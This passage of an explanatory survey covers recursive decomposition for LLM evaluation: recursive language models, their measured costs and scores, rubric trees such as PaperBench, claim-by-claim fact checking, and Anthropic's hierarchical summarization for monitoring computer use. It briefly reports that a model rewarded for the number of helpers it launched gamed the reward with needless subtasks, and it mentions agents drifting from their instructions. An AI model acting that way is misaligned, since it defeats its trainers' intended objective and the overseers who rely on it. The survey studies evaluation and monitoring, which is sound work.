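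As with the second smallest number, the remedy is to change what each leaf reports. If each one reports how much the agent spent, the root can add up the amounts. But someone has to anticipate that kind of fault before the run, and many faults don't reduce to a number, such as a novel's slow change of tone or an agent's gradual drift from its instructions. If each of 30 leaves independently has a 5% chance of reporting its small clue, and the root needs at least three clues to detect the pattern, it receives enough of them only 19% of the time.

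A single pass has all the clues in its input but may not connect them. On the hidden speaker, the single passes were right less than a fifth of the time. Their typical weakness, though, is missing one false statement among hundreds of pages that mostly agree with each other. In *ATLAS*, retrieval and question answering lost the most accuracy with length, and an evaluator needs both to find such a statement. A leaf has only a few pages to search, and its note then has to be kept through a handful of merges.

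Errors are easier to locate in a tree because every node produces written notes. If the 36-call evaluation of the 300-page report wrongly flags a mistake in the summary, a person can check the root's five inputs, then the six leaf notes behind one of them, then ten pages of the report. Fixing the error means rerunning three calls. Meyerson and colleagues argue for similar reasons that small steps are easier to audit, but they did not test this.

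False alarms from a single pass can be almost as easy to trace as those from a tree if the model has to quote the page behind each criticism. Missed faults are harder to find with either method because nothing in the output points to them. Once someone finds one, the tree's notes show whether a leaf overlooked it or a merge dropped it, and the designer can change the instructions at that level. After a single pass, the designer has only a verdict that doesn't mention the fault, and can try a different prompt or a second run.

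The notes help least with the 30 payments. Each note is accurate, so a person who checks them one at a time will find nothing to correct, and rerunning the calls gives the same result. To fix the evaluation, the designer has to change what the leaves report or let one call read the whole record.

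## Measured comparisons of quality and cost

Several experiments have compared a single model call with a recursive method on the same material, recording the cost or running time as well as the score. They all test how well a model answers questions or completes tasks, not how well it judges outputs, so their relevance to evaluation depends on how closely the task resembles an evaluator's work.

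### Keeping the text in a variable

Most of these experiments concern *recursive language models*, or RLMs, a method from late 2025. As Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2026), in *Recursive Language Models*, describe it, an RLM works like this:

1. A program loads the text into a variable in a Python session. The root model receives the question and a few facts about the text, such as its length and its opening characters, but not the text itself.
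2. The root model writes code, for example to print the first ten lines or to split the text at line breaks.
3. The session runs the code and returns a shortened copy of whatever it printed, which keeps the root's context small.
4. The code can also call a function that sends a slice of the text to another model with a question about it. A short loop can make thousands of these *sub-calls*, and the answers go into variables instead of the root's context.
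5. The root repeats this until it stores a final answer.

Most of the experiments use a recursion depth of 1, where the models that receive the slices answer directly. At depth 2, each of these models gets its own Python session and can make further calls. At depth 0, the root model has a Python session but can't call other models.

The tree in OpenAI's book experiment had a fixed shape, and every passage went to a leaf. In an RLM, the root model chooses how to split the text as it works, and it may rely on a keyword search alone. This can save a lot of money, but some pages may go unread.

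The method is most useful on the benchmark OOLONG. One of its texts lists 3,182 general-knowledge questions, such as "What is a tonne?", each with a date and a user number. The model has to work out, for example, whether more of them ask for a description than for a number. The questions aren't labelled by type, so a keyword search won't work, and a model has to classify nearly all of them. An RLM can send the questions to other models in batches to be labelled, then count the labels in code. In OOLONG-Pairs, which Zhang and colleagues built from the same data, the model has to find every pair of users who meet some condition, such as both having asked for a description or an abbreviation.

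### What GPT-5 scored and what it cost

The table gives scores out of 100 and average cost per question from the January 2026 version of the paper. The single pass used GPT-5. The RLM used GPT-5 at the root and the cheaper GPT-5-mini for sub-calls.

| Task | Input tokens | Single pass | RLM | RLM without sub-calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OOLONG | 131,000 | 44.0, $0.14 | 56.5, $0.43 | 36.0, $0.37 |
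| OOLONG-Pairs | 32,000 | 0.1, $0.16 | 58.0, $0.33 | 43.9, $0.69 |
| Questions about a codebase | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 24.0, $0.13 | 62.0, $0.11 | 58.0, $0.18 |
| Questions about 1,000 documents | 6 to 11 million | does not fit | 91.3, $0.99 | 88.0, $0.44 |

(*Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026) lists the RLM's OOLONG score as 56.0, at the same cost.)

On the two tasks where the whole text fitted into GPT-5's context window of 272,000 tokens, the RLM cost 3.1 and 2.1 times as much as the single pass, although Zhang and colleagues describe its cost as "comparable" to that of other methods. The relative increase was larger for the open model Qwen3-Coder, where no cheaper model handled the sub-calls. Its OOLONG score rose from 36.0 to 48.0 and its cost from 6 to 61 cents. On OOLONG-Pairs, its score rose from 0.1 to 23.1 and its cost from 5 cents to $1.02.

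GPT-5-mini kept the sub-calls cheap. Zhang and colleagues give its input price as 25 cents per million tokens, so reading the OOLONG text once costs about 3 cents. The other 40 cents went to writing answers, the root's own turns and any rereading.

The median RLM run cost less than the median single pass, but a few runs in which the model struggled to find an answer raised the mean well above the median. On OOLONG, the mean was 43 cents and the standard deviation was 85 cents. Nine runs at 13 cents and one at $3.13, for example, would have that mean and about that standard deviation. Someone with a single question can expect to pay about as much as for a single pass, but a developer who needs 100,000 verdicts will pay close to the mean for each. At the OOLONG prices, that would total $43,000, compared with $14,000 for single passes.

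Zhang and colleagues describe one of the expensive failures, a $1.12 run in which Qwen3-Coder had to list pairs of users. Its first round of code produced a list ready to return. The model then checked the list, printed statistics about it and rebuilt it with new sub-calls, five times over. It finally wrote a different, wrong answer instead of returning the stored list.

The RLM cost less than a single pass did, or would have, on the two tasks with very long inputs. Many of the codebases didn't fit into GPT-5's window, so the single-pass score of 24.0 is little evidence of how well a single pass works when it can read everything. For the 1,000 documents, Zhang and colleagues estimate that it would cost $1.50 to $2.75 just to read them with GPT-5-mini, compared with 99 cents for the whole RLM run. The RLM can use code to search for documents that are likely to be relevant and leave the rest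 unread. An evaluator can also search this way to check a single claim, but not to find out what a summary left out.

The samples are also small, with 50 questions for OOLONG and 20 for OOLONG-Pairs. A 58-point gap is far too large to be due to chance, but a 12.5-point gap on 50 questions could be.

### Recursion or just code?

An RLM both moves the text out of the model's context and lets the model call other models. Without sub-calls, GPT-5's score on OOLONG fell to 36.0, below the single-pass score, because it had to guess categories from keywords. On the two tasks with very long inputs, removing sub-calls lowered scores by only three or four points.

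Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) reran the method at Apple in *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty*. On OOLONG with GPT-5, the RLM scored 53.0, close to the original result, but the version without sub-calls scored 50.5, compared with 36.0 originally. On the other two tasks, GPT-5 did better without sub-calls, by 5.7 points on the codebases and 3.7 on the documents. Qwen3-Coder did better with sub-calls on all three tasks. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from handling the text through code, and that a strong model may not need recursion.

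The tests used inputs from about a thousand tokens to several million. Below 131,000 tokens, the RLM often scored lower than a single pass. It helped more with structured material, such as code and tables, than with dialogues and ordinary documents, where the answer depends on understanding the text as a whole. Evaluating a novel or a research report involves the second kind of material.

Alizadeh and colleagues' own method has the model write eight different programs for the same question, then picks one by how often its answer recurs, how confident the model says it is and how short its reasoning was. This raised the OOLONG score with GPT-5 to 65.5. They measure cost in time, and the eight programs take little longer than one because they run in parallel. At 43 cents each, however, eight runs cost $3.44, about 25 times the price of the single pass, which had only one attempt.

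The RLM also beats the single pass in a larger test. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) quotes results for GPT-5 on 199 OOLONG questions of many lengths: 59.2 for the single pass, 64.4 for the RLM and 71.8 for a coding agent based on OpenAI's Codex. The RLM's advantage shrinks to about five points when the sample includes shorter texts, and an ordinary coding agent scores higher than the RLM.

Moving the text out of the context can reduce cost. With Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code scored 40.2 on OOLONG at $3.43 per question with the text in its prompt, and 48.0 at $0.98 per question with the text stored outside.

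Deeper recursion has produced mixed results. In the later revision of their paper, Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-5 did better on OOLONG-Pairs at depths above 1. Qwen3-Coder's OOLONG score fell from 48.0 at depth 1 to 26.0 at depth 2 and 32.0 at depth 3, while the cost rose. Qwen3-Coder often writes code with syntax errors, and at greater depths every sub-call can fail the same way.

The quality of the split matters as much as its depth. On a set of hard problems with interdependent parts, GPT-5.2 solved 26.0% of the math problems in one call and 5.6% as an RLM that chose its own splits. With hints from Zhang and colleagues about how to split the problems, the RLM solved 32.0%. Across all subjects, the RLM solved 50.6% without hints and 65.6% with them, compared with 38.7% for the single call. These problems test long reasoning rather than long input. The bills also don't include the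 work a person has to do to figure out how to split the task.

### A reproduction with 20 questions per condition

In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Wang (2026) tried RLMs on two other open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. One task was to find a single number hidden in unrelated text, and the other was OOLONG.

| Task and model | Single pass | RLM, depth 1 | RLM, depth 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
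| Find a number, DeepSeek v3.2 | 100 | 85 | 70 |
| Find a number, Kimi K2 | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| OOLONG, DeepSeek v3.2 | 0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
| OOLONG, Kimi K2 | 86.6 | 60.0 | 55.0 |

DeepSeek's rise from 0 to 42.1 is the largest gain in the table, but the real gain was probably much smaller, if there was one at all. Wang explains in the appendix that in the single pass the model found the answers but wrote long explanations instead of the short form the scoring program expected. Nobody knows what it would have scored with the right format, so there is no usable baseline for the 42.1.

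Formatting also accounts for some of Kimi K2's losses. In one run, the model worked for more than 20 minutes and then returned a line of Python that would have printed the answer, rather than the answer itself. A developer would still count that as a failure, but the fault is in the software around the model, and a better parser might fix it. The failure doesn't show that Kimi K2 reads less well when the text is split into pieces.

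Wang's OOLONG inputs were also short, with between about 1,000 and 65,000 tokens, compared with 131,000 in the original experiment. Alizadeh and colleagues found that RLMs often lose to a single pass at the lengths Wang used. Wang ran each of the 20 questions per condition once, so the fall from 100 to 85 is a difference of three questions. Wang also states a different scoring rule for OOLONG from Zhang and colleagues. A count that is off by one earns 0.25 points by Wang's formula and 0.75 by theirs, although Wang reports checking the scoring against the benchmark's official code.

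DeepSeek took 3.6 seconds on average to find the number in a single pass, 89.3 seconds at recursion depth 1 and 344.5 seconds at depth 2. Accuracy went down despite the extra time. In one depth-2 run, the model was supposed to find a "magic number" in the text but returned 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which physicists call magic numbers because nuclei with that many protons or neutrons are especially stable.

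Part of the delay arises because Zhang and colleagues' software makes its sub-calls one after another, and they expect parallel calls to reduce the wait. Parallel calls wouldn't help when each call depends on the last, or when the model keeps checking an answer it already has. DeepSeek once spent 741 seconds on an OOLONG question and produced fewer than 12,000 tokens.

### Agents trained to delegate

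The models in these tests had little or no training in how to split a task. Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, used reinforcement learning to train one model to act at every node of a tree. Each node receives a reward for its own result and, on some tasks, a bonus for its helpers' results:

reward = own success + λ × (share of its direct helpers that succeeded)

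The bonus uses the share of helpers that succeeded because rewarding the number instead taught the model to launch many helpers on easy, unnecessary subtasks. Training steps took increasingly long, and success on the actual task collapsed.

Gandhi and colleagues compared the result with a single agent trained on the same tasks. In the crafting game, the agent makes an item from ingredients that it may have to craft first. The questions about transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games require adding up events across the transcripts. The web research questions require a chain of searches.

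| Task | Score, single | Score, recursive | Tokens, single | Tokens, recursive | Seconds, single | Seconds, recursive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crafting, easy | 0.97 | 1.00 | 25,000 | 34,000 | 6.6 | 8.8 |
| Crafting, medium | 0.87 | 0.98 | 775,000 | 181,000 | 38.1 | 20.9 |
| Crafting, hard | 0.20 | 0.88 | 8,619,000 | 1,225,000 | 180.0 | 73.3 |
| Transcripts | 0.20 | 0.32 | 15,000 | 325,000 | 12.6 | 175.4 |
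| Web research | 0.24 | 0.40 | 20,000 | 561,000 | 13.3 | 233.0 |

(Tokens and seconds cover only the tasks on which both agents succeeded, or scored above zero in the case of the transcripts.)

The recursive agent scored higher than the non-recursive one in every comparison. It used a seventh as many tokens on hard crafting tasks, because its helpers didn't have to reread one long history at every step, but 28 times as many on web research.

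Prompt caching can make the single agent cheaper than the recursive one on hard crafting tasks, because nearly all of the single agent's tokens were rereadings of its own history. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices and without caching, a hard task would cost about $70 for the single agent and $12 for the recursive one. With cached text at a tenth of the normal price, the costs fall to $7.90 and $5.20. At Anthropic's rate for this model, a fortieth of the normal price, they are $2.80 and $4.60. These estimates use Gandhi and colleagues' token counts, which assume perfect caching, and leave out the fee for storing text. The recursive agent still solves more than four times as many of the hard tasks.

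The time saved depends on whether helpers can work in parallel. In the crafting game, 83.9% of the calls to helpers ran at the same time as others. In web research, where each search builds on the last, only 1.6% did.

The single agent searched the transcripts with code rather than reading them in a single pass, which limits the comparison even though the transcripts seem the closest match to evaluating a long record. Gandhi and colleagues trained it with a 32,000-token window, too small for any of the transcripts, so it learned to search for patterns. On transcripts averaging 175,000 tokens, it used 21,000 tokens in total, so it can't have read them in full. That is why it was fast, and probably why it scored only 0.13. The recursive agent, which read the transcripts in chunks, scored 0.25.

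Gandhi and colleagues also tried a fixed chain, in which each call reads one chunk and passes its notes to the next. The chain scored 0.20, no better than the single agent, but the model had not been trained to work this way. They quote scores of 0.35 to 0.37 for GPT-5-mini, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 on the same benchmark, slightly above the recursive agent's 0.32. The recursive agent runs on a 30-billion-parameter model, so it may still be the cheaper way to get a score in that range.

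### Finding one item, counting all of them, comparing every pair

Whether splitting the text is worthwhile depends mostly on how much of it the answer draws on. The three kinds of task in these experiments all have counterparts in evaluation: finding the one page that refutes a claim, adding up an agent's payments, and noticing that two distant chapters contradict each other. But unlike a model answering a benchmark question, an evaluator often also has to work out what to look for.

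**Finding one item** is now easy for a strong model in a single pass. In *Trained Agentic Context Management*, Sandlund (2026) gave GPT-5.4 whole documents from RULER, a benchmark made up largely of such searches. The model scored 0.954 at both 10,000 and 320,000 tokens. Decomposition can't improve much on that score, and it can waste a lot of time, as Wang's results show. The exception is a collection too large for any context window, such as the 1,000 documents.

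Newer models have been tested on prompts of up to a million tokens. Agentpedia reports GraphWalks results from Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. GraphWalks fills the prompt with a long list of links between points. In one task, the model must name every point that links directly to a given point. Mythos 5 scored 97.5 out of 100 on this task at a million tokens. In the other, the model must follow links outward from a starting point for several steps. Mythos 5 scored 91.1 on that task at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million, compared with 85.9 and 68.1 for the older Opus 4.8.

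Both models got noticeably worse, but the log-loss grew only about 2.5-fold while the input grew fourfold. That is slower than the decline that would guarantee that a tree of weaker calls eventually beats a single pass. According to jc-aiwiki's *claude fable 5 mythos 5*, Mythos 5 ran at its maximum reasoning effort, so the output behind these scores was expensive. Anthropic has released stronger models since.

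**Counting every item** is where long inputs still hurt. Sandlund trained a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to split a document in half repeatedly until each piece fitted into a window of 8,000 tokens, and compared it with GPT-5.4 reading the whole document. On OOLONG they scored as follows:

| Document length (tokens) | GPT-5.4, single pass | Small model in a tree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 0.718 | 0.606 |
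| 20,000 | 0.666 | 0.540 |
| 40,000 | 0.600 | 0.535 |
| 80,000 | 0.539 | 0.561 |
| 160,000 | 0.556 | 0.464 |
| 320,000 | 0.479 | 0.470 |

Sandlund concludes that the small model matches GPT-5.4 above 40,000 tokens. It had a small lead at 80,000 tokens and was nine points behind at 160,000, but with 30 questions per length, both differences are weak evidence. Even rough parity is striking for a model this small. Decomposition should also save money here. Sandlund didn't measure the cost but expects it to be lower because the model is smaller and the work grows only in proportion to the document's length.

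The tree's score for finding the most common words in a document fell from 1.00 at 10,000 tokens to 0.18 at 320,000. Sandlund attributes the drop to merging counts in a way that loses information. A better instruction to the leaves could fix this kind of failure.

Training seems to make such trees affordable. Sandlund also tried Claude Opus 4.6 with the same tools and no training. It built enormous trees and overcounted items, and a test of 100 questions cost $300. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, training a small model on examples of successful RLM runs raised its OOLONG score from 24.0 to 32.0 and cut the cost from 19 cents to 4 cents.

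Summarizing a book also draws on the whole text, though it requires selecting material rather than counting. In Xu and colleagues' comparison of 2024 models, splitting the book helped Llama 3.1 70B somewhat and GPT-4o mini hardly at all. But they scored summaries by word overlap with a reference summary, and that score barely changes when a summary credits an action to the wrong character. The result is therefore weak evidence that splitting produces better summaries, and even weaker evidence that splitting would help a model judge them.

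**Comparing every pair** produced the most lopsided scores, 58.0 for the RLM against 0.1 for a single pass, but the task explains much of the gap. In the run that Qwen3-Coder spoiled, 131 users met the condition, which makes 8,515 pairs. A single pass has to write out every pair, at perhaps ten tokens each, while an RLM's code produces the list with two short loops and the models only have to classify individual questions. A single pass with access to Python could have classified the questions itself and generated the pairs with code.

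That shortcut works because the condition depends on each user separately, whereas a contradiction depends on two pages, neither of which looks wrong alone. If an evaluator cut the 300-page report into 30 chunks and compared every pair, it would need 435 calls, and each page would go through a model 29 times. At Fable 5.2's prices, the input alone would cost about $46 without caching, compared with $1.60 for a single pass over the whole report. A cheaper tree could have each leaf list its claims, then have code or another model match claims on the same subject, but it would find the contradiction only if both leaves had listed the conflicting claims.

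## Splitting the verdict: rubrics, claims and summaries of records

Developers who use a model as a judge often split the verdict into smaller judgments, even when all the material fits in one context window. The model may grade a submission against a tree of weighted criteria or check a text one claim at a time. When there are too many records for one window, a model can summarize each record and then summarize the summaries for a human reviewer.

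### A rubric with hundreds of leaves

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. The agent submits a code repository with a script that has to reproduce the results on a fresh machine. Experts took tens of hours to grade one submission by hand.

For each paper, the team worked with one of its original authors to write a *rubric*, a scoring guide in the form of a tree. The root requires the submission to reproduce the paper's core contributions. The nodes below it cover individual contributions, then more specific outcomes, down to leaves that an expert could each check in under 15 minutes. Each leaf is a check on whether some piece of code is correct, whether it ran, or whether a result matches the paper. The 20 rubrics have 8,316 leaves in total, with 69 in the smallest and 1,963 in the largest.

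A judge model marks each leaf 1 or 0. A program then works upward, giving each parent the weighted average of its children's scores:

parent's score = sum of (weight × child's score) / sum of weights

If one child has a weight of 3 and a score of 0.5, and the other has a weight of 1 and a score of 1, the parent scores 0.625. The root's score is the final grade.

Only the leaves need model calls. Merging is arithmetic, so it costs nothing and can't drop a finding, whereas a model merging notes can. But a problem that no leaf covers will be missed. The design relies on the rubric's writers to ensure that a submission that meets all the children also meets the parent.

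The material the judge reads is mostly not split. For each leaf, the judge receives the paper, the requirement, some of the preceding requirements and the submission's files of the relevant type. If those files don't all fit into the context window, a model first ranks them by relevance to the requirement, and the judge reads at most the top ten. Grading one submission uses about 50 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens. With an average of 416 leaves per paper, that is about 120,000 input tokens per leaf.

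With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, this cost $66 per submission, or 16 cents per leaf. Starace and colleagues estimated that an expert would cost $1,200, assuming 12 hours at $100 an hour. Writing a rubric takes many tens of hours, so the judge saves labor only if the rubric is used for several submissions.

To test the judge, the team graded partial replications of five papers by hand. The o3-mini judge had an F1 score of 0.83 against these grades, and the larger o1 scored 0.84 but cost $830 per paper. GPT-4o scored 0.73 and, at $120, also cost more than o3-mini. The o3-mini judge was best at checking whether results matched (0.94) and worst at checking whether code was correct (0.72), which is the hardest of the three kinds of check to settle from a few numbers.

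Because the final grade is an average, random errors at the leaves largely cancel out. Suppose the judge gets 17% of leaves wrong in both directions, the errors are independent, and all 416 leaves count equally. Random variation then moves the grade by only about two points. But the errors also shift the grade systematically. If a submission really meets a share *p* of the criteria, its expected grade is

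0.83*p* + 0.17(1 − *p*) = 0.17 + 0.66*p*

A submission that deserves 21%, the average score of the best agent in the main experiment, would get about 31%. Two submissions that deserve scores ten points apart would get scores about seven points apart, but usually in the right order. A judge like this is more useful for comparing submissions than for deciding whether one has passed.

Starace and colleagues also tried a coarser rubric. They cut the tree off at a chosen depth, joined the text below each cut into a single requirement, and had the judge score it between 0 and 1. At depth 3, grading cost a tenth as much, and the final grade stayed close to the one from the full rubric. They plotted this for only one submission, called the results preliminary, and mentioned cases where the coarser rubric did badly. Similar final grades are also weak evidence that the judge assessed the individual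 parts similarly, since errors in different subtrees can cancel out.

Even so, they expect better models to make fine rubrics less necessary, with judges increasingly grading whole subtrees at once. That would save money on grading and, perhaps more importantly, some of the time experts spend writing leaves.

### Fifty criteria in fifty calls or in one

The judge can also receive a long list of criteria in a single call and return a verdict on each item.

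Grading a 100,000-token submission against 50 criteria requires reading 5 million tokens if each criterion gets its own call, and 100,000 if one call covers them all. If the provider caches the submission and charges a tenth of the normal price for rereading it, the 50 calls cost as much as reading 590,000 tokens at full price. The table assumes 500 tokens of output per criterion and counts each output token as five input tokens, the usual price ratio. It leaves out the criteria and the fee for storing the text.

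| Method | Input | Output | Total | Relative cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 calls, no caching | 5,000,000 | 125,000 | 5,125,000 | 22.8 |
| 50 calls, rereading at a tenth of the price | 590,000 | 125,000 | 715,000 | 3.2 |
| 50 calls, rereading at a fortieth | 222,500 | 125,000 | 347,500 | 1.5 |
| 5 calls with 10 criteria each, rereading at a tenth | 140,000 | 125,000 | 265,000 | 1.2 |
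| 1 call | 100,000 | 125,000 | 225,000 | 1 |

Caching the submission works only if it comes before the criterion in the prompt, because a cache can reuse only the opening part of a prompt that matches an earlier one. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch used software that put the criterion before the submission. On nearly every call that judged a single criterion, GPT-5.6 Luna's cache covered only the fixed instructions, so they paid full price for the submission.

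Their study includes the most direct comparison of the two methods. Three inexpensive models judged 1,021 texts, such as student essays and chatbot replies, against an average of five criteria each. Judging one criterion at a time took 4.9 times as many calls as judging them all together, but cost only 1.8 times as much for Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 1.2 times as much for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Most of the money went to output, which a judge has to write for every criterion either way.

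Rao and Callison-Burch found little difference in accuracy between the two methods. They made 27 comparisons, one for each model on each of nine sets of texts. The methods were within five points of each other in 16 comparisons, and seven were inconclusive. Judging everything at once was significantly better in two, both on essays and by about six points, and significantly worse in two others, by about five points.

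The methods were similarly accurate but didn't always give the same verdicts. Switching methods changed 24% of Luna's verdicts, 12% of Gemini's and 23% of DeepSeek's. Much of this was noise, since repeating the all-at-once calls on a sample of the texts changed 14%, 7% and 12% of verdicts, respectively.

The texts were also short. In seven of the nine sets, the longest text had 1,114 words. With 100,000 tokens to read for each criterion, input would make up most of the cost, and the cost ratio would be closer to those in the table. The experiment can't show whether a judge checking a long submission for 50 things overlooks more of them than a judge checking for only one.

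*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) examines why the verdicts change. When a model judges several criteria together, its verdict on one can depend on which others are in the list and in what order. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with up to ten criteria each in this test, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict on 89% of criteria whether it judged them alone or in a list, but all the verdicts matched in only 36% of conversations. Rerunning the same evaluation with a different random seed changed at most 2% of verdicts, so most of the changes came from judging the criteria together.

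The effect grew with the length of the list. On science questions scored from 0 to 4, the average gap between the scores Qwen3-32B gave a criterion alone and in a list rose from 0.20 with two criteria to 0.36 with eight. Part of the cause may be that the model attends to its earlier analyses as it writes the next one. In ten examples with a smaller model, 17% of the attention from the second criterion's analysis went to the first's. Training the model to match the verdicts it gives when judging each criterion alone reduced that share to 5% and made its verdicts much more consistent.

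A verdict on one criterion shouldn't depend on which others are judged with it, but the verdict reached in isolation isn't necessarily the right one. Qwen3-32B agreed with GPT-4.1's reference verdicts on 83.0% of criteria when it judged them separately and 81.5% when it judged them together. The much smaller Qwen3-8B agreed more often when it judged them together (77.3%) than separately (72.9%). Related criteria can also give a judge useful context.

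In *RubricEval*, a benchmark that tests whether judges can tell if a response follows an instruction, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that judging each criterion in a separate call was more accurate than judging the whole checklist at once. However, the way they built the benchmark favors that result. Four models first judged complete checklists, and the team discarded every criterion on which the models agreed, so at least one model had misjudged each remaining criterion while judging a checklist. For the easier part of the benchmark, the correct answers are the verdicts that all four models gave when they judged the criteria separately.

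The procedure that biases this benchmark would be a sensible way to grade. Several models each judge the full checklist in one call, and only the criteria they disagree on are then judged in separate calls, one per criterion. On a long submission with 50 criteria, that might leave ten or fifteen to judge separately. This procedure won't catch errors that all the models share.

Long checklists can work in a single call. Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FinResearchBench II*, put around a hundred yes-or-no criteria for a financial report into one prompt. When the same model ran three times, 91% of its verdicts were identical across all three runs. On a sample of 4,052 items, the majority verdict of three models matched that of three experienced analysts 90% of the time. On average, a single model agreed with a single analyst on 85% of items, while two analysts agreed with each other on 81%.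 Luan and colleagues didn't test a separate call for each criterion, so these figures show that one call was good enough for their purpose but don't show whether separate calls would have done better.

Much of the benefit of splitting may come from simply writing the criteria down. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), a model compared pairs of responses to requests for written content. Without criteria, its agreement with people was 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When it graded both responses on every criterion and then gave an overall verdict, all in one call, agreement rose to 0.79.

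### Checking a text claim by claim

A rubric lists what a good submission should contain. To check accuracy, a judge can instead list the claims the text makes. In 2023, FActScore popularized a method in which a model breaks a text into short factual statements, called *atomic claims*, checks each against a knowledge source, and reports the share that the source supports. According to *CREDENCE* (2026), SAFE (2024) looks up each claim with Google searches.

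Suppose a summary contains the sentence "The company opened its Lyon plant in 2019, and exports doubled within two years." A model might split it into four claims:

1. The company opened a plant in Lyon.
2. The plant opened in 2019.
3. The company's exports doubled.
4. The doubling took at most two years from the plant's opening.

Splitting the summary into claims lets an evaluator report that the date is wrong but the rest is right. It can also fail in new ways. A careless split might turn the last claim into "It took two years", which nobody can check. If the original sentence said that exports doubled *because of* the plant, a list that contains only the opening and the doubling would miss the error if that explanation were false. *CREDENCE* cites work by Hu and colleagues, who wrote *Decomposition Dilemmas*, as evidence that splitting too finely can harm fact-checking.

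As with the calls in a tree, more claims mean more chances for a false alarm. If a sentence counts as correct only when all four of its claims pass, a checker that wrongly rejects 5% of true claims will reject 1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5% of completely correct sentences. To wrongly reject only 5% of sentences, it could wrongly reject only about 1.3% of claims. Under this rule, splitting is therefore worthwhile only if it makes each check much easier. FActScore avoids the problem by reporting the share of claims that pass, so a single false alarm among 50 claims lowers the score by only two percentage points.

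*MiniCheck* (2024) tested the all-must-pass rule on several datasets, where claims typically split into two to four parts. Splitting hardly changed GPT-4's accuracy and had mixed effects on specialized fact-checking models, but it multiplied cost and running time by two to four. The paper advises against splitting until it clearly improves accuracy.

Later work found that the benefit of splitting depends on the checker and the evidence. In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025), checkers performed best on claims of a different size from those that FActScore's instructions produce. The paper therefore trains a small model to decide how far to split claims for a particular checker.

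*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that splitting a claim improved accuracy only when each part came with its own evidence. When every part came with the same evidence for the whole claim, splitting could reduce accuracy. This suggests that, for a judge with a 300-page report, finding the right page for each claim may help more than splitting the verdict. Caching has made it cheap to show the judge the whole report alongside every claim, but that is closer to the setup in which splitting didn't help.

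Too little splitting causes the opposite error. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), a recurring mistake was to leave a complicated statement whole and accept it because the evidence supported part of it. In the example above, a checker that finds the Lyon plant in the report may accept the whole statement without looking up the export figures.

No version of this method can detect omissions, because the list of claims comes from the text being evaluated. If a summary leaves out the report's main finding, every claim in the summary can still pass.

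### Summaries of summaries for a human reviewer

Some faults appear only across many records, which together may be far too long for one context window. A user who asks a model to click a button on a website may be testing the site or running a *click farm*, which generates fake clicks to defraud advertisers. An evaluator can't tell which from one record but might be able to from a few hundred.

In February 2025, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, described how Anthropic looked for such patterns after it let its Claude models operate computers:

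1. A model summarizes each interaction, which can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, in a few hundred tokens. The summary covers what the user wanted and what happened as a result.
2. A model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern, with references to typical interactions.
3. The model also assigns a level of potential harm, which determines what people review.
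4. A reviewer reads the report. If it seems to show misuse, the reviewer checks the interactions it refers to and a random sample of others.

This is recursive decomposition of the material, with interactions as the leaves and the report as the root. It adds very little to the cost because the summaries are short. Suppose a user has 300 interactions of 100,000 tokens each, and each summary has 300 tokens. The model reads 30 million tokens at the leaves, and writing and rereading the summaries adds less than 2% to the cost. The model then writes the report from 90,000 tokens of summaries. Larger context windows haven't made this design unnecessary, since a million-token window would hold only ten of the original interactions.

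The root can detect repetition because the notes describe what the user did, not just whether it broke a rule. The model had a list of known kinds of harm and instructions to flag others, and it flagged attempts to buy dangerous materials that the list didn't explicitly cover.

Anthropic staff compared a sample of the interaction summaries with the originals and judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to assess harm. With 300 interactions, a 2% failure rate would leave about six summaries with a serious omission. Those omissions would hardly matter for detecting a click farm, which would show up in dozens of other summaries, but they could matter if only one interaction was harmful. Anthropic also ran conventional classifiers on individual interactions, so the summaries weren't the only safeguard.

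The reports on overall patterns are harder to evaluate. Sumers and colleagues call them highly reliable but give no figures. In the workflow they describe, reviewers went back to the interactions only when a report seemed to show misuse. This catches false alarms but gives little indication of how much misuse the reports missed.

### Wide, shallow rubrics in 2026

Splitting the verdict remains common in recent research. *ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks for agents, uses a model to grade 90 of its 100 tasks, with each criterion written as one short true-or-false statement. The model agreed with human annotators on 90% of sampled verdicts. Its passes were more reliable than its fails, with annotators confirming 186 of 198 passes but only 64 of 80 fails.

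*Autorubric* (2026) compared two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on criteria for research reports. The judges gave the same verdict 78.5% of the time, agreeing most about the weakest of the three systems tested and least about the strongest. Good work is therefore still difficult to judge, even with narrow criteria.

Several systems now spend less on judge calls. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) judges each code change in a single call. Judging all the submissions for a task, typically 15, cost about 8 cents. Writing the rubric, which required an agent to explore the code, cost 25 cents with caching and would have cost $1.16 without it. *RubricSearch* (2026) used rubric scores to train search agents and sent a verdict to Gemini only when Jev, a cheap decision model, was uncertain. The estimated cost of judging fell from $22.56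 to $2.27, and the trained agents did about as well (68.1% against 68.0%).

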